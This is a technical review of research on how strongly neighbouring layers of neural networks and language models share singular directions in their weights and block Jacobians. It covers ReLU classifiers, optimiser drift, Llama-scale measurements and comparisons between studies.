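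On the output side, D_l differs between layers because ReLU switches off different neurons in each one, so the same error signal changes different rows of the weight matrices. The top left singular vectors of adjacent gradients had a mean cosine of 0.04 with ReLU, compared with 0.94 without an activation. Yet the same measure for the trained ReLU weights was 0.94. According to Jeong and colleagues, left-side continuity builds up only in the accumulated gradient, rising from about 0 to 0.71 during training.

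Similar gradients can make the weights similar only if the accumulated updates become larger than the random initial weights. Jeong and colleagues tested this by turning off Adam's adaptive scaling, which leaves small updates like those of SGD with momentum. With ordinary initial weights, continuity stayed at 0.05 even though the gradients were highly continuous. It reached 0.96 when the initial weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

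The same experiment helps explain why continuity is usually limited to the top direction. The σ²-weighted score rose from 0.25 in the standard ReLU network to 0.95 in the network with tiny initial weights. In the standard network, random weights left over from initialization probably dominate the weaker directions and lower the score. Continuity does not guarantee good performance, since the network with tiny initial weights reached only 88.5% accuracy.

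### Rotations that leave a linear network unchanged

Skip connections alone should then suffice, because residual networks without an activation have even more similar gradients than those with ReLU. Jeong and colleagues attribute their low continuity to a rotational freedom. Without an activation, a residual layer multiplies the stream by T_l = I + W_l. Choose any rotation matrix R_l for each point between two layers and replace T_l by

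R_l T_l R_{l−1}ᵀ.

In the product of all layers, each R_{l−1}ᵀ cancels the R_{l−1} from the layer before it, and the embedding and the final layer can absorb the rotations at the ends. The network computes exactly the same function, but W_l has become R_l(I + W_l)R_{l−1}ᵀ − I. If the rotations differ from layer to layer, the singular vectors of adjacent layers rotate away from each other while the loss stays the same.

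Jeong and colleagues demonstrated this freedom in a trained linear residual network. When they randomly rotated the space between each pair of layers, continuity fell from 0.17 to 0.05 with no change in accuracy. In the ReLU network, randomly rotating every weight matrix preserved all singular values but reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 10%. These rotations also scramble everything else the layers have learned, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network needs continuity.

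The weights can drift along these rotations without changing the loss on any example, but gradient flow would never move them that way, because the gradient of each example's loss has no component in those directions. Finite steps can produce some drift. Adam can produce much more, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which gives the update a component along the rotations.

#### A run in which continuity forms and collapses

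The best evidence for drift comes from a linear residual network with near-zero initial weights. Continuity formed early and reached 0.96, so similar gradients had aligned the layers, but by epoch 14 continuity had fallen to 0.16. Accuracy also fell from 92% to 9% around that time, although it later recovered.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the run and removed the part of each Adam update that lay along the flat directions. Its length was 38% of the full update's in the first epoch and up to 86% by epoch 21. Without it, continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 through the period of the original collapse, and accuracy did not crash. Continuity still collapsed at epoch 26 in a run that removed only 70% of the flat part, and by epoch 43 in a run that stopped removing it at epoch 25.

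This experiment changes the proposed cause directly, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of architectures. However, it used Adam and a single seed, and continuity still fell slowly to 0.53 by epoch 50 for reasons they could not identify. When they trained the linear residual network with SGD from ordinary initial weights, continuity was only 0.08, but the learned update had not outgrown the initial weights in the leading direction, so that run gives no evidence of drift under SGD.

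### Does the activation have to break the symmetry?

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input gives a different result from rotating its output. Jeong and colleagues argue that this broken rotational symmetry, rather than nonlinearity itself, keeps all layers in one coordinate frame. To separate the two effects, they needed a nonlinear activation that commutes with rotations.

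They first tried an activation that multiplies the whole vector x by tanh‖x‖. It gave a continuity of about 0.2, like the linear network, and in the first version of the paper they treated this as the decisive control. But the vectors in the network had lengths between about 5 and 41, and tanh(5) is 0.9999, so the activation barely changed them. They acknowledge in the revised paper that it was numerically linear.

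The replacement activation keeps the direction of x and changes its length to ‖x‖^α, so every output has length 1 when α = 0. The table compares this activation with others in the residual network. The accumulated gradient is the sum of the gradients over training.

| Activation | Linear | Commutes with rotations | Continuity of accumulated gradient | Continuity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
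| none | yes | yes | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| fixed permutation of coordinates | yes | no | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| length set to ‖x‖^0.5 | no | yes | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| length set to 1 | no | yes | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.7 | nearly | no | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.1 | no | no | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ReLU | no | no | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The nonlinear activation that commutes with rotations reaches less than half of ReLU's continuity. Jeong and colleagues take this as evidence that broken symmetry produces the continuity, but the details suggest a different explanation. If drift were the problem, the gradients would be continuous and the weights would not, as in the first two rows. With lengths set to 1, however, the weights are almost as continuous as the accumulated gradient (0.44 against 0.48). The shortfall therefore arises in the gradients, as the revised paper also notes.

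The skip connection explains why this control shows so little drift. Suppose the layer computes h + σ(Wh), where σ is nonlinear and commutes with rotations. To rotate the residual stream by R_{l−1} before the layer and by R_l after it, the skip path would have to apply R_lR_{l−1}ᵀ instead of the identity. In a linear layer, W could make up the difference, but here W is inside σ and generally can't. That leaves only a rotation shared by all layers, which turns every singular vector together and so doesn't change the cosines between layers. The control therefore can't show the effect of rotating each layer's basis independently, which is what it is meant to test.

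The permutation, by contrast, doesn't commute with rotations, but the layer remains linear and W can still absorb any rotation between layers. Its continuity stays low. Both results fit the simpler rule that any sufficiently strong nonlinearity inside a residual block fixes the frame. It still seems to matter whether the activation acts on each coordinate separately, because LeakyReLU with slope 0.1 has twice the continuity of the length-1 activation at a similar degree of nonlinearity. But LeakyReLU's advantage comes through more similar gradients, and preventing drift doesn't explain why the gradients are more similar.

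#### ReLUs that are mostly off

A shared average could explain some of these results. The revised paper's measure of broken symmetry implies that only about 0.3% of the squared length of Wh was in positive coordinates in the trained residual ReLU network, so ReLU removed nearly all of it. If the values were symmetric around zero, the positive share would be half.

A residual ReLU layer can only add non-negative numbers to the stream, and these layers have no biases to keep a neuron's pre-activation below zero. But if the stream has a large average that changes little between layers, each layer can use it as a constant input in place of a bias, and give most neurons a negative weight on it. The top right singular vector would then be close to the average direction of the stream in every layer. The top left singular vector would have entries of mostly the same sign, so it would also be similar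 in neighbouring layers. This would produce the observed pattern of high continuity in both top singular vectors and almost none in the second direction.

Tanh partly fits this account. It has no "off" state, so there is no reason for neurons to sit below zero, and left-side continuity was only 0.06, compared with 0.85 on the right. Jeong and colleagues instead say left-side continuity was low because more than 90% of the tanh outputs were saturated and passed almost no gradient. When they scaled the inputs of tanh down to a fiftieth, left-side continuity rose to 0.93. The average-direction account doesn't predict that rise, so it can't be complete. Adding biases to the ReLU layers, or subtracting the average of the stream before each one, would show how much of the 0.96 depends on the average direction.

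### What LayerNorm adds

Without an activation, LayerNorm raised right-side continuity from 0.26 to 0.67 (0.63 in an earlier set of runs). It also spread continuity over more directions than ReLU did. In the earlier runs, the second right singular vectors had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for ReLU, and the σ²-weighted score was higher. Adding LayerNorm to the ReLU network changed the weighted score very little and lowered the top-direction score from 0.96 to 0.89.

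LayerNorm breaks little rotational symmetry, although Jeong and colleagues count it as another way of breaking it. They applied the normalization after the addition, so a layer without an activation computes LN(T_l h). Dividing a vector by its length commutes with every rotation, and subtracting the mean of the coordinates commutes with every rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. The next layer's matrix can undo such a rotation, including the effect of any learned gains, so the layers keep almost all of their freedom to drift. Yet the weights were nearly as continuous as the accumulated gradient, at 0.67 against 0.73. Something other than a fixed frame must have kept these layers aligned, and the experiments don't identify it.

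Transformers usually normalize the input to each block instead and leave the skip path untouched. RMSNorm commutes with rotations of the residual stream, but *ARO* (2026) points out that the computation stays the same only if the embeddings, all layers and the output head share the same rotation. A shared rotation doesn't affect continuity. The residual stream therefore has a common frame even if the MLP blocks contain no activation.

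### From the classifier to language models

Jeong and colleagues trained a small Llama-style transformer with 34 million parameters, eight layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream on WikiText-103 for 10,000 steps. They then measured the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the continuity of the top right singular vectors for matrices that read from the residual stream, and of the top left singular vectors for matrices that write to it. SiLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

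| Matrix | Role | Small model with SiLU | Small model, no MLP activation | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query (Q) | reads | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Key (K) | reads | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Value (V) | reads | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| MLP gate | reads | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| MLP up | reads | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Attention output (O) | writes | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| MLP output (down) | writes | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

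The first version of the paper gave slightly different Llama values for up (0.63), down (0.74) and V (0.14). The value expected by chance is 0.05 in the small model and about 0.012 in Llama. Most Llama matrices are therefore at 50 to 70 times the chance value, and even V is at about ten times.

Each matrix is continuous on the side that faces the residual stream, while the other side shares no coordinates with the next layer. Jeong and colleagues report the same pattern in five more models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, although it is weaker in Gemma-3-12B.

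#### Ablations with one seed

Removing the MLP activation lowered the gate's continuity from 0.66 to 0.37 and raised perplexity only from 41.9 to 43.2. The gate's continuity was about 0.8 with ReLU or GELU in place of SiLU, so the drop is probably real.

The interpretation of the result from removing the activation is less certain. Without the activation, the block multiplies the outputs of the gate and up matrices entry by entry, so swapping the two matrices doesn't change the result. They should have equal continuity, apart from random variation, and they did (0.37 and 0.36). The activation therefore raises continuity in the gate matrix and lowers it in the up matrix. Drift in the residual stream can't explain this, because the skip path and normalization keep its coordinate frame fixed in both versions of the model.

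Jeong and colleagues used one seed for these ablations, so the variation between runs is unknown. The attention output matrix gives a rough idea of how large it is. The matrix's continuity was 0.13 with SiLU, 0.15 with GELU and 0.34 with ReLU, although changing the activation doesn't directly alter the attention block. Differences of about 0.1 in the table may therefore be due to chance.

The other two ablations provide little evidence about continuity because the models didn't learn. Without skip connections, perplexity was 1,700 and the overlap for every matrix stayed near chance. Without normalization, training broke down numerically.

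#### Why the value matrix is different

V stands out in Llama, and it has no nonlinearity acting on its output. Jeong and colleagues propose that such a nonlinearity stabilizes Q and K (through softmax), the gate matrix (through the activation), and the up matrix (through multiplication by the gate).

The comparison with Q and K weakens this proposal, because they have the same freedom as V and O. Softmax acts only on the product of queries and keys, so replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves every score unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Similarly, replacing W_V with AW_V and W_O with W_OA⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. Rotary position embeddings restrict the choice of A for queries and keys in Llama, but GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern without them. If A is a rotation, it also leaves the right singular vectors of W_V unchanged. Only an A that stretches can change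 them, so rotational drift within the head can't make V discontinuous.

Measuring the product W_OW_V removes the influence of A, because A does not change the product. Jeong and colleagues collected the top right singular vectors of all 32 Llama layers and calculated how much of their variation across layers lies in three dimensions. The share was 55% for Q, 19% for V and 24% for the product, compared with about 10% for random vectors. Most of the gap between Q and V remains when the product replaces V, so attention heads in neighbouring layers probably do copy information from different directions of the stream.

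A shared average input could matter here too. Llama's layers have no biases, but a constant input lets Q, K and the gate shift their outputs before a nonlinearity, which changes what the block does. In V, a constant input would only add the same vector to every token's output. Reading the average would then be less useful in V, so its top direction could follow content that differs between layers. Nobody seems to have tested this. The revised paper's only direct test of V adds a SiLU to it, which changes both V's symmetry and what it can usefully learn.

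#### Could a few channels produce the high values?

The high values in Llama could come from a handful of residual stream channels in which every layer has large weights, but the signs of those weights would also have to agree. Suppose four channels carry 80% of the squared length of each of two singular vectors, in equal parts. The expected absolute cosine is about 0.3 if the signs are random and about 0.8, the value for Q and the gate, if they agree in all four channels. The signs would naturally agree if these channels have a large average value of constant sign, because all layers would then receive the same strong input.

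A single direction common to all layers can't fully explain these results, because the calculation with three dimensions first subtracts the average over layers, which removes anything constant, and the remaining variation in Q was still far from random. For the left singular vectors of O, three dimensions held 76% of the remaining variation, and the vectors moved almost along a line from the first layer to the last. The directions evidently change gradually with depth, but they could do so within a few channels. Jeong and colleagues didn't test for that, though deleting the largest coordinates of each singular vector and recomputing the cosines would be a quick check. They also measured the raw matrices without the gains of the preceding RMSNorm, which could raise or lower the influence of particular channels.

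### Other evidence that neighbouring layers are similar

*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) compares individual weight vectors instead of singular vectors. For each neuron in one layer, it finds the highest absolute cosine similarity between that neuron's weights and those of any neuron in another layer. It then fits a Gumbel distribution, the standard distribution for maxima, to these values and uses the location parameter as the score. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the score, so it also works for layers whose hidden units don't correspond.

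The score was highest for adjacent layers and declined with the distance between them, for instance in the query, key and MLP output matrices of Gemma 2 27B. Comparing layers at different distances controls for structure common to the whole network, which a single average over adjacent layers can't do. The first and last layers were an exception to the decline, and Min and Wang suspect that they are similar to each other because both are close to the token embeddings.

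Choosing the best match raises the chance level. For the up matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 neurons and 4,096 inputs, independent random weights would score about 0.06. Layers 7 to 12 of the instruction-tuned version formed a cluster with roughly twice the score of other pairs. If those other pairs are near chance, the typical best match inside the cluster has a cosine of only about 0.12, which is clearly above chance but far too low for the neurons to be interchangeable.

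Min and Wang also found clusters in the value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, around layer 10 and after layer 21. This is consistent with the low continuity of V, because many individual rows can resemble rows in a neighbouring layer while the strongest direction of the whole matrix changes. Measuring subspace overlap for several values of k would show whether the value matrices share a larger subspace beyond the direction of the top singular vector.

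Compression methods offer indirect evidence about such larger spaces. *Basis Sharing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the SVD across layers, so that a group of layers can share one set of basis vectors while each layer keeps its own coefficients. Suppose two d × d matrices each have r important directions. Storing them as separate rank-r factors takes 4dr numbers. One shared factor of rank r′ plus one factor per layer takes 3dr′, so equal storage allows r′ = 4r/3. If the two subspaces have s dimensions in common, together they span 2r − s dimensions, and the shared factor can hold all of them only if s is at least 2r/3. By this simple count, sharing helps only when neighbouring layers have most of their important directions in common, a much stronger condition than having a common top direction.

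Practical results depend on more than this count, because errors in some directions hurt a model far more than errors in others. *CoSpaDi* (2025) uses the same groups of layers in LLaMA-2-7B but represents each column of every layer with its own few vectors from a shared dictionary. It outperformed Basis Sharing at every compression level tested, and it also outperformed versions that compressed each layer separately. So the layers share reusable directions but seem to use different subsets of them. Sharing saves only storage, because the model must still apply the shared basis separately in each layer, as *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) notes.

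Jeong and colleagues tried a cruder form of sharing on their digit classifiers by replacing each pair of adjacent matrices with their average, without retraining. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.9% with ReLU, from 96.3% to 77.1% with tanh, and from 96.4% to 66.0% with LeakyReLU of slope 0.7. The networks' right-side continuity was 0.96, 0.86 and 0.25, respectively, so accuracy fell less where continuity was higher. This is only preliminary evidence, since it comes from three networks and one seed. A common top direction can make averaging less harmful, but the weaker directions, which barely match even in the ReLU network, still carry information that averaging destroys.

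## Overlap between the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks

Yunis suspected that the layers of larger networks align only after the activation and for particular inputs, which weight matrices alone can't show. Some researchers therefore compare block Jacobians instead. A block's Jacobian describes how the block's output responds to small changes around a particular input, so it includes the effects of activation, normalization and attention.

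Three studies have compared the Jacobians of different blocks, with seemingly conflicting results. Two found that blocks within a ResNet or language model share their top singular vectors. The third found that the singular subspaces of neighbouring blocks in language models overlap little more than random subspaces do.

### What a Jacobian adds to the weights

A residual block that computes h + W_out·ReLU(W_in h) multiplies small changes in a given input h by its Jacobian, I + W_out D W_in. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that passes its signal and a 0 for each one that blocks it.

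Suppose W_in is diagonal with entries 5 and 2, and W_out is the identity. The top singular vector of W_in lies along the first coordinate. But on an input that switches the first unit off, W_out D W_in responds only to the second coordinate, so that singular vector is the wrong direction to compare.

In a transformer, normalization divides each token's vector by its length. Making the vector longer therefore doesn't change the next attention or MLP layer's output, so that layer's derivative along the vector is zero, even if its weights strongly amplify that direction. Attention's Jacobian also includes the derivatives of the softmax weights. Because each token's output depends on earlier tokens too, there is a separate Jacobian for every pair of input and output tokens.

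### The identity path changes the singular vectors

A skip connection adds the identity matrix to the derivative of the block's own computation, called the residual Jacobian R, so the full Jacobian is J = I + R.

Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let a block read from e₂ and write to e₁ with strength 1.5, so that R = 1.5·e₁e₂ᵀ. In the plane of e₁ and e₂, J = I + R has rows (1, 1.5) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 0.5, its top reading direction is (1, 2)/√5, and its top writing direction is (2, 1)/√5. Adding the identity therefore raises the cosine between the top reading and writing directions from 0 to 0.8.

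If a second block is a copy of the first, it reads from e₂ while the first writes to e₁, so the write-read overlap of their residual Jacobians is 0. If the second block instead reads from e₁ and writes to e₃, again with strength 1.5, the overlap is 1. The full Jacobians have a squared cosine of 0.64 in both cases, so this value doesn't show whether the second block reads from the direction the first writes to.

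Adding the identity can also make a block's strongest direction the weakest one in J. For example, if a block erases most of the signal along e₁, with R = −0.9·e₁e₁ᵀ, then e₁ is the only direction in which R has a nonzero singular value. In J, the singular value along e₁ is 0.1, and all the others are 1.

The identity has the most influence when R is small. Since

JᵀJ = I + R + Rᵀ + RᵀR,

the top right singular vectors of J are then close to the top eigenvectors of R + Rᵀ. The same is true of the left singular vectors, so J appears to read from and write to the same directions whatever R does. This explains why the untrained middle layers of OLMo 3 had an overlap of 0.95 between their own input and output directions.

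Untrained blocks are close to this limit. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how far block Jacobians in the GPT-2 family deviate from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. The deviation was 5 to 12 times larger after training than at initialization (0.297 compared with 0.025 in the smallest model).

In trained networks, the influence of the identity varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the overlap between J's own leading input and output directions rises from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. The same overlap for R stays below about 0.20 at every depth. Meanwhile, the Frobenius norm of R falls from 96% to 52% of J's, so most of the rise comes from the identity.

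### Residual alignment in image classifiers

Earlier work had examined the singular values of residual Jacobians. Li and Papyan (2023), in *Residual Alignment*, compared their singular vectors across blocks, and later Jacobian studies build on their results. They trained residual networks with 8 or 16 blocks, some fully connected and some convolutional, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They report four findings:

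- The representations of an input after successive blocks lie on a straight line, at equal distances.
- The top left and right singular vectors of the residual Jacobians align with each other and across depth.
- In fully connected networks, the residual Jacobians have a rank of at most C, the number of classes.
- The top singular value is inversely proportional to depth.

For two classes, the first finding follows from the others if each block's output equals its residual Jacobian times its input. All blocks then act along one shared direction, and block i multiplies the component along that direction by 1 + 1/i. The running products of 2, 3/2, 4/3, … are 2, 3, 4, …, so the component grows by the same amount at every block.

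To test for shared directions, Li and Papyan took up to 30 top singular vectors of block j and plotted the matrix

U_jᵀR_iV_j = (U_jᵀU_i) S_i (V_iᵀV_j).

Let J_i be the Jacobian of block i, and let U_j and V_j hold the left and right singular vectors of J_j. The matrix U_jᵀ J_i V_j is diagonal if blocks i and j have the same left singular vectors and the same right singular vectors. It had a clear diagonal for almost every pair of blocks. The diagonal persisted when U_j and V_j were exchanged, which suggests that each block also writes to the directions it reads from. In these networks, then, blocks that share directions also have write-read overlap, because the next block reads from the directions the previous one writes to.

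The evidence is mostly visual. Each set of plots uses a single input, and without an overlap score it is hard to tell a strong match from a moderate one. But untrained networks showed no diagonal across blocks, so the diagonal in trained networks comes from training.

The training settings probably made the alignment stronger than usual. Li and Papyan used a weight decay of 0.1 for convolutional networks, 200 times the common value of 0.0005. They say the higher value strengthens the alignment without harming accuracy. Their convolutional networks reached 87% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

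More classes led to alignment in more dimensions. The alignment also became stronger with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training, presumably because a block whose predecessor may be skipped also has to work with the output of earlier blocks.

#### Why skip connections would force a common direction

When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from an eight-block network, the alignment across blocks disappeared. They concluded that skip connections cause the alignment. This fits Jeong and colleagues' later finding that weight continuity is much lower without skip connections.

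However, the test can't show whether neighbouring blocks of a plain network match as the linear theory predicts, because the theory requires U₁ = V₂ and the plots check whether U₁ = U₂ and V₁ = V₂. Exchanging U_j and V_j doesn't help, because the plot then also requires the first block's reading directions to match the second block's writing directions. In Jeong and colleagues' plain linear network, continuity was at chance while write-read overlap was six times chance.

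Li and Papyan's theoretical model shows why skip connections demand more. It treats the residual Jacobians as free matrices and minimizes

ℒ(wᵀ(I + R_L)⋯(I + R₁)x, y) + (λ/2)(Σᵢ‖Rᵢ‖²_F + ‖w‖²),

where w is the final classifier, y is one of two classes, and x is the displacement of one input from a point on the boundary between them. They prove that at least one best solution has rank-one Jacobians that all share the same singular vectors and have equal top singular values.

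The reason is already visible with two blocks. The network's output is then

wᵀx + wᵀR₁x + wᵀR₂x + wᵀR₂R₁x.

Let Rᵢ = sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The two middle terms are largest when v₁ and v₂ lie along x, and u₁ and u₂ lie along w. For the last term to be largest, u₁ must also lie along v₂. These conditions all hold only if x, w and every singular vector lie along the same line. The penalty depends only on the sizes of the singular values, so rotating the singular vectors does not change it.

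Without skip connections, only wᵀR₂R₁x would remain. This term still requires u₁ = v₂, but the shared direction is arbitrary, so the linear theory's prediction holds again and nothing would make the two blocks read from the same direction.

The proof covers a single input and two classes, and does not show that training reaches the solution. In a real network, the Jacobians at different inputs come from the same weights, so they can't vary independently. The model also predicts equal singular values, but in the trained networks they fell with depth. Li and Papyan attribute this difference to evaluating the model's Jacobians at the boundary between classes instead of at training examples.

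### Coupling between transformer blocks

Papyan and another group of coauthors then extended the comparison to language models. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30 pretrained models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They took prompts from six standard benchmarks and computed each block's residual Jacobian at individual tokens, with the rest of the prompt present.

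Their score compares the Jacobian R of one block with the top K singular vectors U′ and V′ of another:

c_K = 1 − ‖U′ᵀRV′ − S_K‖_F / ‖s_K‖₁.

S_K is the diagonal matrix of R's top K singular values, and ‖s_K‖₁ is their sum. The score is 1 if the two blocks have the same top K singular vectors on each side, in the same order. Like same-side continuity of weights, it compares left singular vectors with left and right with right. It handles near-equal singular values better than a diagonal of cosines because, if two singular values of R are equal, rotating the corresponding left and right vectors of the other block together leaves the score unchanged. Aubry and colleagues also define a variant of the matrix with U′ and V′ exchanged, to compare left with right across blocks.

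The matrices U′ᵀRV′ for different blocks had a visible diagonal in trained models but not in untrained ones. The same pattern appeared for different tokens at a fixed depth, most consistently when each Jacobian described a token's effect on itself. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling with K = 10 started low and grew throughout training, increasingly between adjacent blocks.

Across models, average coupling correlated with the mean score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. With K set to a tenth of the model's width, a regression gave R² = 0.8. Coupling predicted benchmark scores better than parameter count, depth or width did.

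#### The score for unrelated blocks

These results are harder to interpret because c_K isn't 0 for unrelated blocks. If two Jacobians have independent random directions, U′ᵀRV′ is nearly zero and the score is about

1 − ‖s_K‖₂/‖s_K‖₁.

With K equal singular values, this is 1 − 1/√K, which gives 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410, a tenth of the width of Llama-3 8B. With one dominant singular value, it is close to 0. The score therefore depends on the shape of the spectrum as well as on the match between directions.

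This could contribute to the correlation with benchmarks. If the i-th singular value were proportional to 1/i, unrelated blocks would score about 0.74 in the smallest GPT-2 (width 768) and 0.82 in Llama-2 70B (width 8,192). The larger model has much better benchmark scores, so a correlation would appear without any real coupling. Width can't explain the whole result, because coupling predicted benchmark scores better than width did, but differences in the shape of the spectrum might explain more of it. Applying random rotations to each model's Jacobians and recomputing the score would give a proper baseline.

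An earlier version by Aubry and colleagues found a similar correlation (R² = 0.75) with a different score, the total size of the off-diagonal entries of U′ᵀRV′. This score is also lower when the Jacobians are smaller, so the correlation doesn't settle the question. Models from the same family also share data and training methods, so 30 models provide fewer than 30 independent data points.

The growth during Pythia's training is more convincing. The top ten singular values of a large random matrix are nearly equal, so unrelated untrained blocks should score about 0.68. If training concentrates strength in fewer directions, this baseline score falls, and a rising score would have to come from better matching between blocks.

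Aubry and colleagues also found that the length of a token's vector grows roughly exponentially with depth, and they derive this from coupling. If every block has the same symmetric residual Jacobian R and adds R times its input to the stream, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s grows as (1 + s)^l. But the assumption that each block adds R times its input is doubtful for transformers that normalize before each layer, because normalization makes that product close to zero even when the block adds a large vector. The observed growth needs another explanation, such as each block adding a vector whose length is proportional to that of the token's current vector.

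### Write-read overlap in three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the leading output directions of one block's Jacobian and the leading input directions of the next block's, ‖U_lᵀV_{l+1}‖²_F/k with k = 64. This is the quantity closest to the linear prediction. They averaged each block's Jacobian over 1,000 tokens before taking the SVD.

| Model | Chance level | Full Jacobian J | Residual Jacobian R |
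|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.025 | 0.016 | slightly raised in late layers |

They describe the overlap between full Jacobians as at or below chance in all models, but in trained OLMo it is twice chance. All three trained models also have a spike in overlap at the last layer, of 0.068 in Llama, 0.106 in OLMo and 0.050 in Gemma.

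Removing the identity raises the overlap only to 1.2 times chance in Llama, but to 3.8 times chance in OLMo, where the overlap is between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. The rise in OLMo's middle layers had begun by step 471,000, a third of the way through pretraining, so training creates some write-read overlap in OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts leave open whether OLMo's architecture or its training accounts for the difference from Llama.

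The overlap is small in absolute terms. If 3 of the 64 directions matched perfectly and the rest were random, the score would be 0.061, almost exactly OLMo's average. A score of 0.15 corresponds to about nine perfectly matched directions.

#### Low-rank products without overlap

The product of all the blocks' Jacobians describes how a small change in the first block's input affects the last block's output. In Llama, this product had an effective rank, computed from squared singular values, of about 7 out of 4,096. Small changes therefore end up in very few directions. This might seem to require neighbouring blocks to pass their strongest directions to each other.

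Long products of Jacobians become low-rank even when neighbouring directions are unrelated, because any direction that happens to be amplified more comes to dominate. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) also shows that if the product of the later layers has well-separated singular values, multiplying it by the earlier layers barely changes its leading output directions, for a wide class of earlier layers. The leading directions of a partial product can therefore match those of the full product without overlap between neighbours, so a match is not evidence of such overlap.

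In one control, Fernando and Guitchounts test how much coordination between blocks matters by applying an independent random rotation to each block's Jacobian, turning its input and output directions together. This preserves the block's singular values and the angles between its input and output directions, but destroys any match with other blocks.

In Llama, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 16.5, which is still very low. In OLMo it rose from 55.5 to 305, close to the untrained network's value of about 326. The calculation kept only 512 directions, so the larger values may be too low. OLMo's low-rank product therefore depends heavily on how the blocks are oriented relative to each other, while Llama's depends on this much less. This agrees with the overlap scores, although the rotations also destroy matches between weaker directions and between distant blocks.

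### Do the three studies conflict?

| | Li and Papyan | Aubry and colleagues | Fernando and Guitchounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | image classifiers | over 30 language models | three language models |
| Vectors compared | left with left, right with right, and left with right | main score: left with left, right with right; variant: left with right | left with right |
| Identity path | removed | removed | included and removed |
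| Number of directions | 10 to 30 | 10, or a tenth of the width | 64 |
| Strong directions count more | yes | yes | no |
| Inputs | one training image | single tokens in a prompt | average over 1,000 tokens, each without context |

The choice of vectors is probably the main reason for the different results. The measures can be far apart. For example, two copies of the block that reads from e₂ and writes to e₁ have a coupling of 1 and a write-read overlap of 0.

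The measurements on language models suggest something similar. Within a single Llama block, the leading input and output directions of R overlap by less than about 0.20. Under perfect coupling, the next block would read from the same input directions as this one, so the write-read overlap between the two blocks would equal the within-block value and also stay below about 0.20. On their poster, Aubry and colleagues describe coupling as blocks adopting a common basis, but their main score allows the common basis for reading to differ from the one for writing.

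ResNet classifiers differ from Llama because each of their blocks reads from and writes to nearly the same directions. With ten classes and strong weight decay, a block has few useful directions besides those that separate the classes. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, more than the residual stream has dimensions, so the number of outputs does not limit its blocks in this way. High overlap in the classifiers is therefore compatible with low overlap in Llama.

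#### Identity and number of directions

Subtracting the identity nearly doubles the overlap in OLMo, which explains part of the difference. The subtraction explains almost none of the difference in Llama, where R is still close to chance.

Weighting 64 directions equally could hide a few strong matches, as OLMo's scores illustrate. Llama can't have even one perfect match per pair of blocks, because that would raise the overlap to about 0.031, well above the measured 0.019.

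The full Jacobians also limit how similar neighbouring blocks can be. In Llama's late layers, the leading input and output directions of J overlap by 0.56 within a block. If neighbouring blocks had nearly identical residual Jacobians, their full Jacobians would be nearly identical too, and the overlap between blocks would also be about 0.56. The measured overlap between blocks is close to chance, apart from the spike at the last layer. So any coupling in these layers must be limited to part of the matrix, at least after averaging over tokens.

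#### Averaging over inputs

Averaging the Jacobians over tokens can lower or raise the overlap. If a block's response along some direction is positive for half the tokens and negative for the other half, it cancels in the average. Conversely, suppose one block writes to e₁ for token A and e₂ for token B, while the next reads from e₂ for token A and e₁ for token B. The overlap is 0 for each token, but the averaged Jacobians have the same two-dimensional subspace, so their overlap is 1.

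Averaging the Jacobian over tokens is likely to cause cancellation in Llama's gated MLPs. The derivative multiplies each hidden unit's gate weights by its "up" signal, which can be positive for one token and negative for another. Jeong and colleagues found more continuity in Llama's gate matrices than in its up matrices (0.80 against 0.61), so averaging may weaken the part of the Jacobian that neighbouring blocks share most. But Aubry and colleagues found strong coupling between tokens, which suggests that some common directions should survive averaging.

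Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through a block alone, without the rest of its prompt. The softmax over a single score always equals 1, so the token's attention weight on itself is fixed at 1 and the query and key matrices have no effect on the Jacobian. In a full prompt, this weight is usually below 1, and changing the token's vector also changes its attention weights. The relative contributions of attention and the MLP to the same block's Jacobian may therefore be quite different in the two studies of language models.

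Nobody seems to have separated these effects by changing one at a time. Both groups studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, though from different generations. For either model, residual Jacobians computed at single tokens in full prompts would be enough to compare singular subspaces left with left, right with right and left with right, for k = 1, 10 and 64. Averaging the same Jacobians over tokens and repeating the comparison would show how much of the difference comes from averaging.

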